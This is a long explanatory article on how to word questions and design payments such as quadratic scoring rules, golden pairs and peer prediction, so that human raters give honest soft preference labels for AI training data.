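Suppose Lena, a rater who used to teach physics, compares the two explanations of why the sky is blue. She chooses B, the longer and more exact one. She is 80% sure that B is better, thinks the difference is small, and expects 65 out of 100 raters to choose A. The table shows how she would honestly answer six kinds of question.

| Question | Lena's answer | What it measures | What she can't express | Typical failure |
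|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How much better is your choice?" (four to eight levels across both sides) | Slightly | Size of the quality gap | How sure she is | Raters read the words differently |
| "How sure are you?" (not very, fairly, very) | Fairly | Her own doubt | Size of the gap | Raters report the size of the gap instead |
| "How likely is it that your choice is the better one?" (50–100%) | 80% | Her own doubt | That most raters would choose A | Too many answers of 100% |
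| "What is the chance that A is better?" (0–100%) | 20% | Her own doubt | That most raters would choose A | 50% used for "no idea" |
| "How many of 100 raters would choose A?" | 65 | Agreement share | That she prefers B | Raters assume that others share their taste |
| "A, B or about the same?" | B | Direction | Size or doubt | Ties used to avoid hard pairs |

Lena answered two different questions, so a developer would get a soft label for A of 0.20 from her percentage and 0.65 from her count. Correcting for overconfidence wouldn't bring the two numbers together, because Lena isn't overconfident.

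Rewording the question above a 50–100% scale doesn't solve this. If the question is how likely another rater is to agree with her, Lena's answer is 35%, but the scale starts at 50%, so she has to report 50% or switch her choice to A.

Developers choosing among these formats have little research to guide them. Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes affect the answers. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from other tasks.

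### Verbal scales

A verbal strength scale can offer a tie in the middle if it has an odd number of levels; otherwise, raters must choose a side. The number of levels in a dataset can differ from the number raters saw. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), for example, describes NVIDIA's HelpSteer labels as having seven levels, but raters had six, and the seventh, zero, comes from averaging.

Adding levels helps only if raters use them. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), a project on writing peer-review questions, annotators scored individual questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the scores were 1s or 5s, and the researchers switched to yes-or-no answers. The annotators were the researchers themselves, so unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to explain the extreme scores.

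Raters also need to agree on what the levels mean. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on the 600 pairs of phone screens, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time and the same one of the four options 38.6% of the time. So when two designers agreed on the screen, they also agreed on the strength about 62% of the time. If both had ticked "much better" at random, at the overall rate of 24%, they would have matched on strength 63% of the time. On a single pair, one designer's strength rating was therefore almost no help in predicting another's, even though some types of screen drew more strong ratings than others.

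Words for probability cause similar trouble. The UN's climate panel reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. For *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what the panel's phrases meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers' answers closer to the official meaning and helped them distinguish the phrases better.

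A labeling project can do the same. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had 328 people rate how likely one statement was given another, on a slider from 0 to 100 with a guide to what its different parts meant. They first did five practice items with feedback. Probabilities can define "fairly sure" but not "slightly better", because the size of a quality gap isn't a probability.

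For strength, one way around the problem is to compare each rater's answers only with that rater's other answers. *ResponseRank* describes DistQ, a method in which raters see two comparisons, pick the one that is easier to decide, and then judge that one, so no one has to know what "much" means. The answers rank the pairs but don't show how far apart they are, and the rater has to read four responses to give one preference.

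Another option is to ask for answers in a unit people already share, such as money. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labelers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for over 25,000 pairs. They argue that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas "slightly better" and "much better" have no known ratio. They suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that labelers who name larger amounts don't dominate.

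In one of their examples, the worse response to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message, and a labeler valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both responses explained "nuclear family" adequately, and the improvement was valued at 0.13. Ratings should separate the medicine pair from the comma pair in the same way. But the labelers didn't pay these amounts, so the amounts are still opinions, and someone who doesn't notice that the medical claim is false won't offer much to avoid it.

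### Half a percentage scale or all of it

Most two-choice experiments in psychology use a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, because someone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be right should switch to the other one. This reasoning works when people are asked which answer is right, but not when they are asked what other people would choose, as Lena's case shows.

The shorter scale can also produce overconfidence by itself. Suppose a rater has no idea which response is better, and their answers vary by ten points either way. On the full scale, they answer 40% half the time and 60% the other half, which averages 50%. The half scale starts at 50%, so the 40% answers become 50% and the average rises to 55%.

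A full scale has a different weakness: people can lose track of which end means what. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, check for this in their protocol for comparing text generators. They ask for both the chance that X is better than Y and the chance that Y is better than X, and drop anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. They also tested the direction of the question in an experiment with image generators, and it made no significant difference to how far the average answer was from 50%.

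An answer of 50% can be ambiguous on either scale. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, found that people who write down a probability often use "50" for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they don't know. Showing people a numbered scale reduced this. On a preference pair, a rater who thinks that people would split evenly is giving the developer a soft label of 0.50, while a rater who has no idea is giving no information.

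People also round their answers, which usually adds little error. If a rater's reports are calibrated, moving a report by e adds e² to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest ten points moves a report by at most 0.05, so it adds at most 0.0025 to the score, and about 0.0008 on average. Dividing the range into seven equal categories adds about 0.0017 on average, and using three adds about 0.009.

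In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to categories that match common verbal phrases. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Rounding probably reduces accuracy less for preference raters. The designers' strength ratings improved the Brier score by only 0.002 in total, so a scale with steps of ten points is likely to be fine enough. Rounding up to 100% would still do harm, because it turns a soft label back into a hard one.

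### A percentage question that beat a rating scale

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran the clearest published comparison between a probability question and a verbal or numbered scale. Ninety crowdworkers each read stories written for five prompts by four sizes of GPT-3 and by a human, without knowing who wrote each one. They rated the stories on a five-point scale and, for each pair of writers, estimated the percent chance that the first wrote better than the second.

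The researchers expected five results: each model would beat the next smaller one, the human would beat the smallest, and the human and the largest would be about equal. Answers to the probability question matched all five. For example, the average chance that the second-smallest model was better than the smallest was 69%, and the average chance that the human was better than the largest model was 54%, which was not significantly different from 50%. The five-point ratings matched only two. They did not show either of the expected improvements between the three larger models, and put the largest model significantly above the human.

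This is good evidence for asking people to compare systems directly, but weaker evidence for using percentages instead of words, because the two methods differed in more than the scale. One asked about each story separately, and the other asked raters for an overall verdict on two writers after they had read five stories by each. Asking "Which is the better writer?" with two buttons might have worked just as well.

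In the image experiment, people who had seen only one image from each generator were surprisingly certain which generator was better. The researchers suggest that these people failed to imagine how much a generator's output varies, and recommend showing at least four examples. Preference raters also see only one response from each side. They can be sure which response they like, but a developer shouldn't treat their certainty as evidence about the models that wrote the responses.

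The question also doesn't specify what would make the answer true, because nobody can observe an event that settles whether "X is a better writer." If the question is instead how many other raters would agree, a developer can check the answer by collecting their votes.

### Asking for a count of people

Replacing "65%" with "65 out of 100 raters" makes clear what the number refers to, but it may not make raters better calibrated. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked people for their confidence in each quiz answer and then, after every 50 questions, how many they had got right. Average confidence was too high, but the estimated counts were not. This doesn't show that "65 out of 100" works better than "65%" for a single pair, because each count covered a whole batch of answers, and people may judge a batch differently from a single question whatever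 the wording.

The count question depends on people knowing something about others' tastes, and Koriat's students were sometimes wrong about which option was popular. A developer should therefore keep each rater's own choice as well as the estimate. If Lena's fellow raters choose B 60% of the time but estimate that 35% would choose it, the developer can detect the mistake by comparing the two figures, whereas with only the estimates it would go into the training data unnoticed.

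### Ties, and pairs a rater can't judge

A tie option affects how raters handle close pairs, and its wording matters a great deal. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models and can call a tie. For the typical pair of models with plenty of votes, 11.4% of votes were ties. The figure was 21.1% where the two models won about equally often, so ties tend to mark close contests. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators were told to answer "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. Six of the 35 annotators gave that answer, in a total of 10 of the 720 judgments.

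Raters who call a tie seem to find the two responses about equally good. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), some people read two responses and others heard them. They scored each response on a slider from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden, and then chose a winner or called a tie. When readers called a tie, their two scores were 3.3 points apart on average. When people chose a winner, the average gap was 41.7 points for readers and 27.9 for listeners, although the words were the same. A developer who converts slider gaps into labels would need a separate conversion for speech.

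The obvious way to use a tie is to label it 0.5. Suppose 48 of 100 raters choose A, 32 choose B and 20 call a tie. The average label is 0.58. If the same raters had to choose, and the 20 split evenly, A would get 58%. The tie option leaves the average unchanged but lowers the variance of a single label from 0.24 to 0.19, because the 20 raters no longer have to pick at random. Discarding the ties, as Lee does to get a best case for his statistics, raises A's share to 60%.

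The even split is an assumption. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also makes it, and argues that under that assumption, forced choices distort estimates of how strongly people prefer one response. This matters if a developer uses score differences to measure strength of preference, but not if they want the share of raters who would choose A, which forced choices measure accurately by definition.

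Forcing raters to choose can also reveal preferences that a tie would hide. NVIDIA's raters, for example, expressed preferences between responses that they had scored as equally helpful. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion using simulated observers. When they answered "no preference" for any difference below a threshold, the results were more precise but understated the real differences.

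Until recently, few preference datasets let raters mark a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found no substantial dataset with ties and noted that annotation guidelines usually ruled them out. Some newer datasets, such as the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, allow them.

None of this covers the medicine pair. A rater who can't tell which medical claim is true doesn't think the responses are equally good, and 0.5 would describe neither the truth nor the rater's view well. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares synthetic voices in Indian languages, splits the tie into "Both Good" and "Both Bad". This gives developers more information about quality, but there is still no option for a listener who is unsure.

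*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tries to measure that doubt directly. Raters move one slider for how much they support a response and another for how much they oppose it, and the interface displays whatever is left of 100% as hesitation. But a rater who is certain that a response is mediocre might set support to 30% and opposition to 20%, which the interface would display as 50% hesitation. A button marked "I can't judge this pair" is simpler and harder to misread.

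### Six people's percentages against fifty-one people's votes

The fullest test of asking individuals for soft labels comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as frog and truck. In an earlier project, CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labeled each photograph, and the split of their votes served as a soft label. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested whether a few people could supply the same information if each gave probabilities.

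They recruited 248 people in the United States and chose 1,000 photographs, mostly ones that had divided the earlier voters. About six people saw each photograph. Each person gave:

1. the most probable category, with a probability from 0 to 100;
2. optionally, the second most probable category, with its probability;
3. any categories that the photograph definitely did not show.

The instructions also asked people to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, but this only framed the task, and people didn't give a separate estimate for those workers. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the researchers spread the remaining 10% across the categories that the person hadn't ruled out. They then averaged the six people's labels.

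The six raters' labels resembled the votes of the 51 earlier voters. Photographs that had divided the voters also got more spread-out labels from the six, with a correlation of 0.60. Raters were also fairly consistent when a photograph appeared twice. About 7% changed their top category, and the rest changed the probability they gave that category by an average of 6%.

Collecting full answers required fewer people than voting did, but more time in total. A full answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a single vote, so six answers took 192 seconds per photograph, while 51 votes took about 92.

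Collins and colleagues then trained image classifiers on different labels for 900 of the photographs and ordinary hard labels for the other 6,100. They scored the classifiers by how well their predicted probabilities matched the votes on unseen photographs, with lower scores meaning a closer match.

| Labels for the 900 photographs | Error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.03 |
| Every category equally likely | 1.60 |
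| Six people's probabilities | 1.37 |
| 51 people's votes | 1.33 |

Probabilities from six people did almost as well as 51 votes. But labels with no information achieved about two thirds of the improvement over hard labels, apparently by making all the classifiers' predictions less confident.

The percentages contributed little. The error was 1.30 when the researchers ignored them and split each person's label evenly between the top two categories, and 1.28 when they used the percentages and the ruled-out categories. Both figures have a margin of about 0.06, so there may be no real difference. For this comparison they trained on one person's label at a time, which lowered all the errors. Collins and colleagues conclude that the percentages provide useful information, and the results on most of their measures lean that way, but most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which category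 a person considered second.

That is a problem for preference labeling, because a preference pair has only two options. The second choice is always the other response, so a soft label can add only the percentage.

Asking for confidence adds proportionally much less time to a preference comparison than to labeling a photograph, because the rater has to read two long responses anyway. Readers in the study by Broukhim and colleagues took 79 seconds per pair. Collins and colleagues estimate that each extra answer takes 6.4 seconds, which would add about 8%. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers similarly reported that naming a price made each pair take 6–10% longer.

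The comparison with a panel's votes also applies here, since those votes estimate the agreement share. But the photographs had correct answers, so disagreement about a blurry frog came from error. Raters who disagree about length may want different things, so six people's reports could be a less reliable guide to how a population would split.

### What expert elicitation adds

Researchers who collect probabilities from experts rarely ask for a single number straight away. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested a four-step procedure in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and finally the chance that the truth lies between the two limits. Experts were less overconfident with this sequence than when they were asked for a range at a fixed level of confidence. Starting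 with the limits probably helps because it makes people think of reasons their best guess might be wrong.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses such questions in a group process. Experts research the question and answer it privately, then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the differences. They then answer privately again, and the analyst averages these second answers.

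Lena could use the individual part to give limits of, say, 40 and 80 raters out of 100, with a best guess of 65. The developer could tell from the width of her range whether she knows how people divide over such pairs or is guessing. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a similar pair of sliders. Ten annotators for each language read an AI model's answer and mark the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the wording seems to convey.

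At Collins and colleagues' rate, all four steps would take about 26 seconds, a third of the time spent on the pair. That is too long for every pair in a large dataset, but reasonable for a few hundred pairs a project uses to check its raters. The discussion step suits only pairs with a factual answer, because discussion can erase real differences of taste.

### A recommended wording

A developer who wants soft labels could ask two questions on every pair and add a third if the size of the difference matters.

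1. "Which response is better for the person who wrote the prompt?" The options are A, B and "I can't judge this pair".
2. "Imagine 100 other raters with the same instructions. How many of them would choose A?" The rater answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with a number at every ten and no starting position.
3. "If you had written the prompt, how much would you pay to get the better response instead of the other one?"

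Raters should choose a response before they give any number. The choice gives the developer a hard label to fall back on if the estimates are poor. The interface should lock the choice before showing the next question, as in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, where listeners commit to an overall verdict before rating the details. Otherwise a rater who realizes that most people would choose A may go back and choose it too. Comparing responses also gives steadier results than scoring them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated single items.

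A rater who sees no difference can pick either response and answer 50 to the second question, so a tie option would add little. A project that asks only the first question should offer "about the same" and count it as 0.5. Raters should also have an "I can't judge this pair" button, which keeps uninformed guesses out of the labels and lets the project send those pairs to an expert. Some raters will use the button to skip hard work, so the project should track how often each rater clicks it.

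**Asking how many raters would prefer A, on a scale from none to all,** has the best theoretical support. The rater estimates the agreement share, which is what the soft label should be, and Lena can report that most people disagree with her. The experimental support is indirect, because Collins and colleagues used the 100 workers only as a framing and didn't test the task without it. The question is always about A, whichever response the rater chose, so the answer needs no conversion. The project should randomize which response appears as A, because raters tend to favor the one they read second.

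The scale should show numbers in steps of ten. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin's result favors a numbered scale over an empty box, and finer steps would gain almost nothing. Broukhim and colleagues hid the numbers to avoid anchoring, which makes sense for a score with no natural unit, but a count of people has a natural unit, so raters need to see the numbers.

Asking raters to put a price on the strength of their preference has the thinnest evidence, since it comes from five labelers' hypothetical payments. A developer who only wants to find the large differences could use "slightly" and "much" instead, and compare each rater's answers with that rater's usual ones.

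## Can payment by a scoring rule produce honest confidence reports?

A rater who earns the same fee for reporting 60% and 95% has no financial reason to work out which is closer to the truth. Paying more for accurate reports can provide one, but under a badly chosen formula, honest reports earn less than exaggerated ones. Suppose a project pays one cent for every percentage point the rater gave to the actual outcome. A rater who believes that A has a 70% chance of winning a vote expects 58 cents from reporting 70% and 70 cents from reporting 100%. Raters would therefore have a financial reason to report certainty when they have doubts, which would turn the graded labels back into hard labels.

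### Why the quadratic rule rewards honesty

The quadratic rule uses the Brier score as a payment. The rater starts with a stake and loses a share of it equal to the squared difference between report and outcome. If the rater believes that A has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever the rater reports. The other term, (q − p)², is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when q = p, so the rule is proper.

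The scoring rule also penalizes misreporting only slightly. A rater who believes 70% and reports 90% loses, on average, 0.2², or 4% of the stake. With 10 cents at stake on each pair, that is 0.4 cents, which a rater earning $18 an hour makes in less than a second.

By the same arithmetic, the scoring rule is too weak an incentive to make raters read carefully. Suppose a careful rater would arrive at 70%, while a lazy one skips the responses and reports 50%. The lazy rater's expected penalty is again 4 points higher. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, reading a pair took 79 seconds, which is worth about 40 cents at $18 an hour, so the stake would have to be about $10 per pair to make reading worthwhile. Fees and checks on effort have to provide the incentive instead.

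The logarithmic rule is also proper. A rater who reports q pays −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the penalty for a confident mistake is very large, and for being wrong at 100% it is infinite. No project can collect an infinite penalty, so it would have to limit reports to a range such as 1–99%. The table shows how much a rater who believes 70% would lose on average by reporting something else, as a share of the largest possible difference in payment.

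| Report | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule, limited to 1–99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 8.4% | 16.9% |

The logarithmic rule discourages near-certain reports more than the quadratic rule does, but it is worse at discouraging ordinary exaggeration. Some such trade-off is unavoidable. Healy explains in *ExpEcon Methods*, his course notes on experimental economics, that any other proper rule with payments in the same range punishes small misreports less than the quadratic rule does for at least some beliefs.

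### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

The proof assumes that people care only about their average earnings. A risk-averse person will accept lower average pay to make it steadier, and under the quadratic rule they can do this by moving their report toward 50%. If a rater believes an event is 80% likely, an honest report earns 96% of the stake if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't. A report of 70% earns 91% or 51%. A rater with the same belief who values money by its square root, a common textbook form of risk aversion, would do best to report about 74%.

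Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a remedy in which the person receives a fixed prize if their squared error is smaller than a random number. The percentages above then become chances of winning. Because there is only one prize, anyone who wants it should maximize their chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk. For a belief of 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic rule.

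Risk matters less to a rater who earns a few cents on each of several hundred pairs, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The binarized rule is more useful when a project pays a large bonus on a few pairs.

### Explaining the incentive increased false reports

The binarized rule became popular among economists. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it works when people understand what it pays. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn had been selected, such as 8 in 10, then asked them to report it with the right answer on the screen. All the students could win $8 and read that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

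| Information about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the method | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The false reports in the first group were off by 17 percentage points on average and tended toward 50%. Another group started without the numbers but was shown, after each round, the chance of winning that its reports had earned. The share of its reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

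Hedging can look attractive because it greatly raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case and barely lowers it in the likely one. Someone who is 99% sure and reports 89% raises their chance from 2% to 21% in the unlikely case, and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% in the likely case. Several students wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. When the researchers dropped the question about beliefs and just offered the lotteries, most people still didn't choose the one with the best overall chance of winning.

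The bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, asking people how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants did not see the payment numbers, men were 15 points more confident than women who performed equally well. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A labeling project could lose real differences between pairs in the same way.

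Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias. This rules out errors in the analysis but not peculiarities of the experiment. But in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel collected new data on similar easy questions and found few false reports, whether or not participants saw the payment numbers. For a jar in which 12 of 20 balls were red, 96.6% of individuals who saw the numbers answered correctly, compared with 92.1% of those who didn't. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7%.

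Healy and Kagel suspect the Pittsburgh interface, where people clicked on a slider while the payment numbers changed beside it. The slider alone can't be the cause, because the group without numbers used it too, but the changing numbers may well be distracting. Healy and Kagel also had people answer in pairs and read the pairs' chats. Under the binarized rule, 18 of 61 teams either searched the payment calculator for a good number or departed from a belief they had stated. These teams did so mostly on difficult questions, when they had little idea of the answer.

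Their most surprising result comes from a rule that, much like the one-cent-per-point formula, rewards exaggeration. On the jar question, people would have earned more by reporting 100%, but 89.8% of individuals reported the correct 60%. Most people seem to answer a question honestly if they understand it, whichever answer pays the most.

Healy and Kagel prefer a price list, which needs weaker assumptions than the binarized rule. In each of 100 rows, the person chooses between a prize if the event happens and a stated chance of the same prize, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely should bet on it up to row 70 and then switch to the stated chance. The experimenter draws one row and carries out that choice, so someone who exaggerates risks getting the worse option. But the incentive is only half as strong, since reporting 90% on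 a belief of 70% lowers the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, compared with 4 under the binarized rule.

The Pittsburgh experiment shows that displaying the payoffs can backfire. It doesn't show that payment itself backfires, as is sometimes claimed, because every group in it could win money. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. Direct comparisons with unpaid questions are more favorable to payment. Danz and colleagues cite several that favor it, and of the two that Healy and Kagel list, one favors the quadratic rule and one finds no difference. Unpaid answers tend to be noisier and include more reports of 50%.

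### Scoring against a hidden panel

All these experiments had an outcome to score against. For preferences, the simplest substitute is the hidden vote of a second rater chosen at random.

Lena, who preferred the more exact explanation of the blue sky, is 80% sure that B is better but expects 65 out of 100 raters to choose A. If the project scores her probability for A against one hidden vote under the quadratic rule, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 65%. The payment is proper for the agreement share but not for her own certainty. If the screen asked "How sure are you that B is better?" and the project scored the answer against that vote, she would maximize her expected payment by answering 35%, and a rater who noticed this would report her forecast of the vote instead of her certainty.

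The project also has to score the probability that the peer chooses A, not the probability that the peer agrees with the rater. Scoring agreement would reward the 58% reports that almost erased a 70/30 majority in an earlier example.

Scoring against a single vote makes the payment depend heavily on luck. If Lena reports 65%, she loses 12% of the stake when the peer chooses A and 42% when the peer chooses B. Scoring her against the share of a 20-person panel that chooses A removes most of the luck. Her best answer stays the same, because the quadratic rule rewards reporting the average of what she expects.

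The project should pay a bonus only for the estimate. If it also paid Lena for choosing what the panel chose, she would switch to A, and the hard labels would lose the minority's preferences. For the same reason, the panel members should earn a flat fee for their votes.

### Golden pairs

Many labeling projects mix in a few golden questions, which have known answers, and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like all the others. They tested this with 90 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each person judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of them golden, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both golden pairs right.

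For 45 people, the golden pairs looked ordinary, and a reward model gave one response in each pair a probability above 99.99%. For the other 45, the same pairs contained an instruction to click a particular response.

| Type of golden pair | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
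| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of check picked out more accurate raters. The ordinary-looking pairs seem to have done this better, but the gaps differ by only 4 points. With 45 people judging seven pairs each, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful. The participants also reported only their choices, not how confident they were.

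Golden pairs of this kind would be a poor basis for paying for confidence. On a pair whose answer is 99.99% certain, the best report is 100%. Disguising the pairs doesn't help. A rater who feels 65% sure about a pair earns or loses money only if it is golden, and in that case their choice is probably much more likely than 65% to be right. Raters therefore profit by reporting near-certainty on every pair. To reward calibration, a project needs to score pairs drawn at random from the ordinary ones, including those that split a panel 55 to 45.

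A company can also check raters against their own earlier answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring this self-consistency and works out how to pay raters based on the result. It models a rater who judges some pairs carefully and answers the rest at random. The company can pay a bonus for passing a threshold or pay in proportion to the average result, and each scheme is compared with an ideal in which the company sees effort directly. With n checked judgments, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks like 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus and like 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 42% of its earlier size with the threshold bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. The threshold bonus gains less from extra checks because raters can ease off until they only just pass.

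This theory is about effort and covers only choices between A and B. Paying for consistency also has a loophole, because a rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent.

### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction schemes base payments only on the raters' answers. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree. This gives Lena a reason to choose A, which she expects to be more popular, and raters earn the most if they all click the same button every time.

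*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleverer version called correlated agreement. Lena gains a point if her answer on a pair matches Omar's on the same pair, and loses a point if it matches Omar's on a different pair. Agreement then earns points on average only if it depends on what is in the pair. Suppose honest raters agree on 70% of pairs and the project randomizes which response appears as A.

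| What both raters do | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Always click A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The method removes the reward for answers that ignore the pair. Such answers can still be an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to change, but it is unattractive because it pays nothing. The last row shows a much more serious problem for preference labeling. Raters who all follow an easy visible cue earn more than twice as much as honest ones. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that honesty is best doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a rater whose peers are honest.

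Most such guarantees also concern the average score, but projects often pay in other ways, such as a bonus above a cutoff. Suppose raters flag factual errors, honest raters flag 20% of responses, and two honest raters both flag the same response 12% of the time. The peer truth serum, a scoring method, gives more points for matching on rare answers, here 5 for a shared flag and 1.25 for a shared "no error". An honest rater averages 1.5 points per response, and one who flags everything averages 1. But if the project rewards only top scores, flagging everything pays better, because it gives a 20% chance of scoring 5 points on each response, compared with 12% for the honest rater.

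Zhang and colleagues look for payments under which honesty improves a rater's chance of reaching any given score. The binarized rule does this by turning the score into a lottery ticket, but the payment then depends less on effort and more on luck. For questions with two answers, they propose enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many answers of each kind will count. If the number is 50 of each and a rater clicks A 60 times, the program switches ten of those to B at random, then counts agreements. Raters no longer gain by clicking the popular answer too often, but they could still gain by choosing the longer response, because that produces about 50 of each answer.

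### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of raters choose B over A but the typical prediction was 30%, B's supporters each receive ln(40/30) = 0.29 and A's supporters each receive ln(60/70) = −0.15. Raters also earn a separate payment for accurate predictions.

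Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, note that this can make people answer truthfully even when they believe they are in the minority. Lena's own preference for B is slight evidence that B is popular. Raters who prefer A lack that evidence, so she should expect the average prediction for B to be a little too low. The argument holds only if there are many raters, the others answer honestly, and everyone starts from the same beliefs and treats their own taste as evidence about everyone's.

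The serum would be easy to add because it uses the same two questions as the wording recommended for soft labels, a choice and a count. But a project that already has a hidden panel can pay raters directly for an accurate count, without tying payment to the choice.

Experimental evidence on peer prediction is discouraging. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which groups settled on untruthful equilibria more often than on the truthful one.

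### Scoring against an answer key that is sometimes wrong

The medicine pair has a right answer, but the project may have only a fallible reviewer to check it. If the reviewer picks the wrong response 20% of the time, a rater who is 90% sure of A expects the reviewer to choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, the rater therefore maximizes their expected payment by reporting 74%.

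Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rule corrects for the reviewer's mistakes. Let S be the ordinary score for the verdict that the reviewer gave, and S′ the score for the opposite verdict. With errors of 20% in both directions, the payment is

(0.8 × S − 0.2 × S′) / 0.6.

For a report of 90%, the ordinary scores are 0.99 if A is right and 0.19 if B is right. The surrogate payment is 1.26 if the reviewer says A and −0.08 if the reviewer says B. If A is right, these payments average 0.8 × 1.26 − 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.99, and if B is right, they average 0.19. The rater therefore expects the same average payment as under a perfect answer key, so a rater who is 90% confident still does best by reporting 90%.

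This rule makes the rater's pay depend more on luck. The two possible payments are 1.33 apart instead of 0.80, and they would be 4 apart with a reviewer who is wrong 40% of the time. A project that knows the reviewer's error rates could also keep the ordinary rule and use a statistical correction to convert 74% back to 90%.

Often nobody knows the error rates. Liu and Chen's uniform dominant truth serum estimates them from how often pairs and trios of raters agree, then uses a peer as the reviewer. If all raters give the same single answer to every task, the estimated error rates add up to 1 and the method pays nothing. When peers' answers are informative and there are enough tasks and raters, honest answers earn the most, even if the peers are not honest.

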